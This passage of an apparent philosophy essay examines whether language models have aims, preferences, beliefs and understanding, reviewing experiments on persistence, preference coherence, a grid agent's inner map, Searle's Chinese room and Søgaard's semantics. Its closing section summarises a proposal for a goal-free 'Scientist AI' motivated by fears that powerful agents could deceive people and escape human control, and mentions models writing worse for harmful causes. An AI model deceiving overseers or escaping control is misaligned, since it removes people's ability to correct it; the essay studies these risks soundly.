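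In another test, the tower collapsed when it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models that did well on the main tasks also tended to rebuild more, except for the Gemini models. This suggests that persistence was a fairly general trait of a model and didn't depend only on the task. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, and developers have since released much more capable agents, so the scores are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

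A more basic limitation of the measure is that a high score may not show that a system has an aim. A thermostat that turns the heating on whenever the room is too cold makes full use of its one ability, so it could score 1, but few people would say it has an aim in the sense that a dog does. A low score doesn't mean that a model has no aim, either. Everitt and colleagues point out that they tested only the goal in the prompt, and that fine-tuning may have taught a model to finish quickly or keep its answers short. A model that stopped measuring early might have been pursuing one of those goals instead.

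### Coherent preferences

Mazeika and colleagues looked for goals that nobody had put in the prompt. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer.

A model's answers form a cycle if it prefers the parrot to a bicycle, the bicycle to a holiday and the holiday to the parrot. If it answered by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would produce cycles, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

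The researchers then gave each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the parrot's average utility is one point higher than the bicycle's, for example, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. Such utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

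Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense. But coherent choices can come from something much simpler. A program that always picks the option that comes first alphabetically will never produce a cycle of preferences, though it doesn't want anything. The answers about paintings are better evidence because the model wasn't choosing between two options in front of it, although it still only had to say what it would do.

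Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect how well a model works. They first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations, as if for a competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version and low in the other. Other models then judged which piece of writing was better, without seeing the prompts.

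| What the researchers compared | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer against "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is no better than chance, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives made no difference. Yet the models could have written better, since they did when asked to make an effort. They behaved like the rat that keeps pressing the lever at the same rate however much the food is worth. The effect of "world-class" is also what we would expect if a model writes as the character in the prompt would.

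The result doesn't prove that the models lacked preferences, since a conscientious translator does equally good work whether or not she likes the client's cause. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. But they did write worse when success would help a harmful cause, so the consequence made some difference. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and a habit of holding back near such topics could explain this. They also mention an earlier study in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and refusals, with mixed results for the quality of their work. They did not test the most advanced models.

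*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a similar link in economic games. It used models' answers to preference questions to predict the outcome of the last round, when there were no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would get. So a model's stated preferences, even if coherent, may be a poor guide to what it will try to bring about.

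### An agent looking for a square

Arghal and colleagues tested an agent's behaviour and examined its inner states. The agent, OpenAI's openly available model GPT-OSS-20B, had to move one step at a time through a grid to a goal square. The prompt described the whole grid in text.

Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference to the agent's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. This is fairly good evidence that it chose its steps because of where they led. But when there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its unhelpful moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

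They also trained a probe to read a map of the grid from the agent's inner activity. The map was blurry, but it usually put the agent and the goal in roughly the right places. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid would have been right if the map had been accurate. These mistakes resemble Nadia's trip to the drawer after her husband had moved her passport. If the agent's mistakes have the same explanation as hers, the agent has a goal and states that help it pursue that goal, and those states misrepresent the grid.

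The comparison needs some caution because the agent can move in only four directions, so some wrong moves will match an inaccurate map by luck. The researchers also had trouble showing that the agent used the states they had found. Changing the activity in a single layer, at the points where their probes could read the map, did not affect its moves. They could change its moves only by altering all the layers at once, at certain points in the text.

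A second probe predicted the agent's next moves before it made them. Just before the agent answered, the probe got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. Using activity from before the agent began to reason, it identified the first five moves only 7.3% of the time, but guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time. So the agent seems to have had a rough plan that went beyond its next step.

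### Which systems are aimless

A base model can still fairly be called aimless. It can write the lines of a character who wants something, and it may plan a few words ahead, but its training does not reward it for bringing anything about. When it adds "The bridge is closed" to a flood bulletin, we can explain the sentence by what such bulletins usually contain, and supposing that the model also wants something explains nothing more. This judgement relies mainly on how base models learn, because the experiments on rhyme, effort and navigation used models that had been trained further.

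Fine-tuned models are harder to classify. Their developers reward whole answers, and the models plan, rank outcomes consistently and keep up a fairly stable character. But they often fail to use their full abilities, and they don't seem to work harder for outcomes they claim to prefer. A chatbot working through a user's problem probably isn't aimless, but we don't yet have good evidence that it has goals that last from one conversation to the next, rather than a collection of trained habits.

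A language agent working on a task has an aim in the ordinary sense. The delivery agent checks the road because the answer will affect the route, and if the detour is closed too, a capable agent will look for a third road. Its goal comes from the user and may disappear when the task ends, and a change of prompt may divert the agent more easily than it would a person. But while the task lasts, the goal affects what the agent does with its sentences. After writing "The bridge is closed" in its notes, it avoids the bridge because it has a parcel to deliver. If the user had asked it to photograph closed bridges with a drone, the same sentence would have led it to send the drone there.

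## What each view implies about understanding

People who argue about whether language models understand often confuse four different claims: that a system's output has meaning, that a state inside it has content, that the system believes something, and that it understands. A delivery agent that avoids a bridge because of its own note seems to have taken in what it wrote, but whether it understands is a separate question.

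### Four attributions

A machine at a fair sells slips printed with sentences such as "You will meet a sailor." The slip means something because somebody wrote it in English, but nothing inside the machine represents a sailor. So a system's output can have meaning even if its inner states represent nothing.

Ines is looking at two lines with arrowheads at their ends. One looks longer, though she has measured them and knows they are equal. Some state of her visual system represents the lines as unequal, but she doesn't believe they are. An inner state can therefore have content that the system as a whole doesn't believe.

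A mechanic tells Ravi that his car's alternator has failed. Ravi believes him but doesn't know what an alternator does. He couldn't explain why the battery keeps going flat or say what would show that the mechanic was wrong. He has a belief about the alternator without understanding the problem.

These claims don't fall into a simple order, because Ines understands the sentence "The lines are unequal" without believing it. "Understanding" can also mean knowing what a sentence means or grasping how something works. Arguments about chatbots mostly concern the first sense, while Ravi has trouble with the second because he doesn't grasp how cars work.

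Some philosophers separate these claims when they discuss language models. According to Millière and Buckner, Emma Borg thinks that a model's outputs get their meaning from the linguistic community, but that the model lacks the original intentionality needed for conscious understanding. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that models have inner states with content, but leave open whether models have beliefs.

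An experiment by Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann shows why the step to belief is difficult. They tested probes that researchers had trained to tell from a model's activity whether a statement was true. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. They had probably learned to detect something else, such as whether a sentence looked like a simple positive claim from Wikipedia. The states the probes read may have had content, but they weren't a record of what the model took to be true.

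### The man in the Chinese room

Rothschild (2024) points out in *Language and Thought* that René Descartes and Alan Turing both treated intelligent conversation as a mark of reason. Descartes thought no machine could manage it, and Turing proposed it as a test for machines. John Searle argued in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) that a machine could pass such a test without understanding anything.

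Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese characters. He uses the rule book to work out which characters to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the sheets contain stories and questions about them. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying, and the question is whether he ate it. Searle passes back characters that mean he didn't. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that they have anything to do with hamburgers. He argues that a computer running the same program would be doing only what he does, so it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

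One objection is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese, just as a person understands English though no single brain cell does. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what the characters meant. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because a program running in his head might support an understanding that he couldn't report in English. A language model also contains nobody in the man's position, so his failure to understand doesn't show that a model understands nothing. The story is more useful for asking what the man lacks, which we can test by changing the story.

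Suppose the people outside Searle's Chinese room promise to release the man inside after a hundred good answers. The characters would then serve an aim he cares about, but he still wouldn't understand them. It also wouldn't help if whoever wrote the rule book had a purpose in mind. The man doesn't intend to tell anyone about a hamburger, but he couldn't form that intention without knowing what the characters mean, so the missing intention is a result of his not understanding them, not the cause.

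The man doesn't lack consciousness either, though he lacks the experience he has when he reads English. If a drug made every character feel familiar, he might feel that he understood the story, but he still couldn't say what it was about. So that kind of experience isn't enough for understanding. We can't tell from the thought experiment whether understanding requires some conscious experience, because the man is conscious in every version.

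Suppose somebody gives the man in the Chinese room a menu with pictures next to the characters and lets him order lunch. He will soon learn which characters get him a hamburger. The menu links the characters to the world, but a Chinese–English dictionary would help him just as much without showing him anything new. I think he lacks a way to connect the characters with things he can already think about. A link to the world is one way to provide this, and it may matter more for a base model, which has no language that it learned by living among the things people talk about.

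### The robot reply

Another objection to Searle is the robot reply, which is about a computer that controls a robot with cameras and limbs. The robot could see hamburgers, pick them up and hammer nails. Defenders of this reply say the robot would understand Chinese because its symbols would be connected with what it saw and did.

Searle replies that his critics have already conceded that running a program isn't enough, since they want to add a causal connection with the outside world. He also argues that he could do the computer's work inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives would come from the camera, and some he passes back would move the robot's arms. But he wouldn't know this, so he would understand no more than before.

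The man can see what the picture menu connects, but he can't see what the robot's wiring connects. Searle is right that this hidden wiring wouldn't teach the man any Chinese, but the robot reply is about the robot. If a Chinese request for a hamburger leads the robot to look for one and bring it over, its inner states guide its actions through the man's work, much as ours guide our actions through the work of brain cells. Someone who explains belief by action can call these states the robot's beliefs, if it also has aims.

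Searle would deny that the robot understands if its behaviour came only from a program. He thinks understanding depends on causal powers that brains have and programs lack. He may be right, but he doesn't say which powers these are, so we can't check whether some other machine has them.

### Søgaard's five positions

Much of the later debate is about which kind of meaning a model could learn. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes *inferential* semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from *referential* semantics, which concerns relations between words and things. He sorts existing views into five positions:

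1. Models have only syntax, the patterns in which words follow one another. He places Searle here, along with Bender and Koller.
2. Models have inferential semantics but not referential semantics. Piantadosi and Hill hold this view.
3. Models have both, because the structure of their inner states matches the structure of the world.
4. Models have both, because their words belong to the right chains of use. Mandelkern and Linzen are among his examples.
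5. All models have inferential semantics, but only chatbots that have learned from human feedback can have referential semantics. He places Butlin here, and also Coelho Mollo and Millière, although the latter argue tentatively that text prediction can sometimes be enough.

Søgaard doubts the syntax-only position. Models are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they have to predict it, and good predictions draw on connections between concepts. To infer that somebody who bought a car bought a vehicle, a model must in some way encode that cars are vehicles.

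Søgaard's evidence for reference is that researchers have produced bilingual dictionaries by lining up the word vectors of two languages, without giving the computer any translations. He calls this *weak* referential semantics, because it relates one representation to another and not to the world. Newman's problem was that almost any structure matches any other if every relation counts, and Søgaard answers that the measure of distance between vectors is fixed in advance. That rules out many matchings, but fixing the relation still left two ways to match the three towns on a road. Lining up English with German also connects words only with other words, so the dictionaries are better evidence of shared structure than of reference.

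Søgaard argues against the view that chains of use are enough by imagining two models trained on the same text. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but the first relies on a connection between slamming and doors, and the second on a connection between Benny and doors. Their words have the same history, yet the first model seems to understand better. Søgaard concludes that inner structure and outside history can both contribute. For example, a model's colour words may depend more on structure, and its names more on chains of use.

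The example is a good reason to deny that the other model *understands* the word "door", but no reason to deny that its sentence is about a door. Søgaard notes that "having semantics" can refer to output, inner states or understanding, and assumes that producing words and understanding them depend on the same capacities. If we separate the claim about understanding from the claim about what the sentence represents, someone who thinks words inherit their meaning can accept his example and keep that view.

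### Attributing understanding because it is useful

We can't observe understanding directly in other people either. In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) argue that we attribute understanding to people because this lets us predict what they will do without studying their brains. Drawing on Dennett's intentional stance, they suggest asking when it would be reasonable to treat language models the same way.

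If we think that Marta understands how yeast works, we can predict that she will move her dough somewhere warmer if it fails to rise in a cold kitchen. We can test similar predictions about a model. Rothschild, for instance, asked ChatGPT what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg. Millière and Buckner report that models which solve advanced mathematical problems can still fail on variations of simple trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. If we had credited such a model with a general understanding of weight, we would have made the wrong prediction, so it is safer to attribute understanding in degrees and one subject at a time.

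The pragmatic approach would also let us say that the Chinese room understands Chinese, since doing so would help us predict its answers. Searle would object that an attribution can be useful without being true. Sailors, for example, navigate by treating the stars as points on a turning sphere, though no such sphere exists. van Dijk and colleagues could answer that we also have only behavior to go on when we judge whether other people understand. But Searle would say that he knows from his own case what it is like to understand English, and that the man in the room has no such experience with Chinese. The pragmatic approach gives a good reason to talk about a model as if it understood, but to show that there is nothing more to understanding, its defenders would also have to explain away what Searle says he knows.

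### Four systems and five views

The table applies the five views to four kinds of system. The chance generator picks English words at random and occasionally produces a sentence.

| View, and what it is about | Chance generator | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Language agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's intention: does the system mean anything by its sentences? | No | Probably not | Disputed | Disputed |
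| Capacity for action: does it have beliefs? | No | No | Disputed | Probably, during a task |
| Function: do its inner states have content? | No | Yes, at least about text | Yes, but disputed whether about the world | Yes, but disputed whether about the world |
| Community's words: do its sentences have meaning? | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inner structure or inference: do its inner states have content? | No | Probably | Probably | Probably |

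Lederman and Mahowald deny that the chance generator's sentences have meaning as a whole. Someone who thinks English words and grammar are enough for meaning could say that such a sentence is as meaningful as an example in a grammar book. I think Lederman and Mahowald are right, because the author of the grammar book put the words in that order to make a sentence.

Whether a chatbot or an agent means anything by its sentences depends mainly on how much a communicative intention requires. An agent more plausibly means something when it tells a driver that the bridge is closed so that he will take another road, because the message helps only if he believes it. It is unclear whether the agent also relies on the driver recognising what it is trying to do.

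Whether a fine-tuned model has beliefs is disputed because we lack good evidence that its aims last. For agents, the dispute is about what counts as a desire. According to Millière and Buckner, Butlin (2025) thinks a system that pursues a goal has desires only if it also uses its goals in practical reasoning and has learned a coherent set of them. Most agents get their goals from designers, so if belief requires desires in Butlin's sense, most agents have no beliefs. Stalnaker's looser definitions require only the right tendencies to act, and a capable agent has these while it works on a task.

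The disputed entries about function depend on whether fine-tuning rewarded a model for matching the facts or for matching people's opinions. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* allows for understanding that isn't directed at the world, so a model whose states concern only opinions might still understand something.

No view in the table settles whether a system understands, because most are theories of something else. Conceptual role semantics comes closest to a theory of understanding. If Ravi learned how the alternator is connected with the engine, the battery and the lights, he would gain most of the understanding he lacked.

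### An AI built to understand without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) fear that powerful AI agents could deceive people and escape human control, so they propose a *Scientist AI* "designed for understanding rather than pursuing goals". It would only estimate how probable an answer to a question is. They think a base model has no goals either, but they want the Scientist AI to model the world, not just what people write.

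The proposed system has two parts. A *world model* produces theories that could explain the evidence, and an *inference machine* uses them to answer questions. Suppose there are two explanations for a crack in a bridge. One has a probability of 70% and implies a 1% chance of collapse this year, while the other has a probability of 30% and implies a 40% chance. The system should average them:

P(collapse) = 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.127

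A system that relied only on the likelier explanation would report a risk of 1% instead of nearly 13%.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out two of the plan's requirements in more detail. Developers must never reward the system for the consequences of its answers, and the system must distinguish "somebody claimed that *x*" from "*x*". If most texts called Sydney the capital of Australia, the system would record that they made this claim. It would treat "Sydney is the capital" as a separate hypothesis and assess how well that hypothesis explains all the evidence.

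In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the nonprofit LawZero, its scientific director, Bengio, describes the system as "trying to understand the world and report its beliefs honestly". If belief requires desire, that description is wrong, because a system without goals would have no beliefs to report. Somebody who holds that view could still say that the system's states carry information, and that an agent relying on its estimates would have beliefs. But it would be odd if the system began to understand bridges only when somebody connected it to an agent.

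If having a function is enough for a state to represent something, the system has a stronger claim to understanding, because training would keep its states for helping to explain the evidence. The requirement to separate facts from claims is meant to make those states about the world. This might fail, because a state that tracks what careful sources say could explain most texts as well as one that tracks the facts. Bengio and colleagues assume that training will favour states that track the facts, since one fact can explain many texts, but they accept that researchers still have to test this.

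Conceptual role semantics gives the most support to the claim that the system understands, because the system would connect causes with effects and give reasons for its estimates, which is much of what we expect from somebody who understands bridges. If words already have their meaning when the system uses them, its statements about bridges are meaningful, but that leaves open whether it understands them. Bender and Koller define understanding as working out what a speaker intends. A system that explains why people write what they do might manage this, even though it would have no communicative intentions of its own. Searle would say that it understands nothing if it only runs a program.

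An engineer could use the system without settling whether it understands anything. She needs to know whether events it gives a 13% probability happen about 13% of the time, and she can check that against the record. The same is true of developers who use the system to review an agent's plans, such as a proposed software patch. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the system's predictions with independent verification, which would be sensible even if everyone agreed that it understood software.

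The dispute about what the system's states represent matters more in practice. If they track what people claim, its estimates will be worst where nearly everyone is mistaken, which is where scientists would most like its help. The developers haven't yet given a complete method for separating claims from facts, and their safety argument doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

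A system without goals would also be less useful if learning how the world works required pursuing them, for instance by choosing experiments. Bengio and colleagues think the system's probabilities could guide the choice of experiments, and they would put any planning in separate code that people can inspect. Researchers can build both to find out whether this works as well as training an agent. If it doesn't, developers will be tempted to give the system goals, which would remove the main reason for building it.
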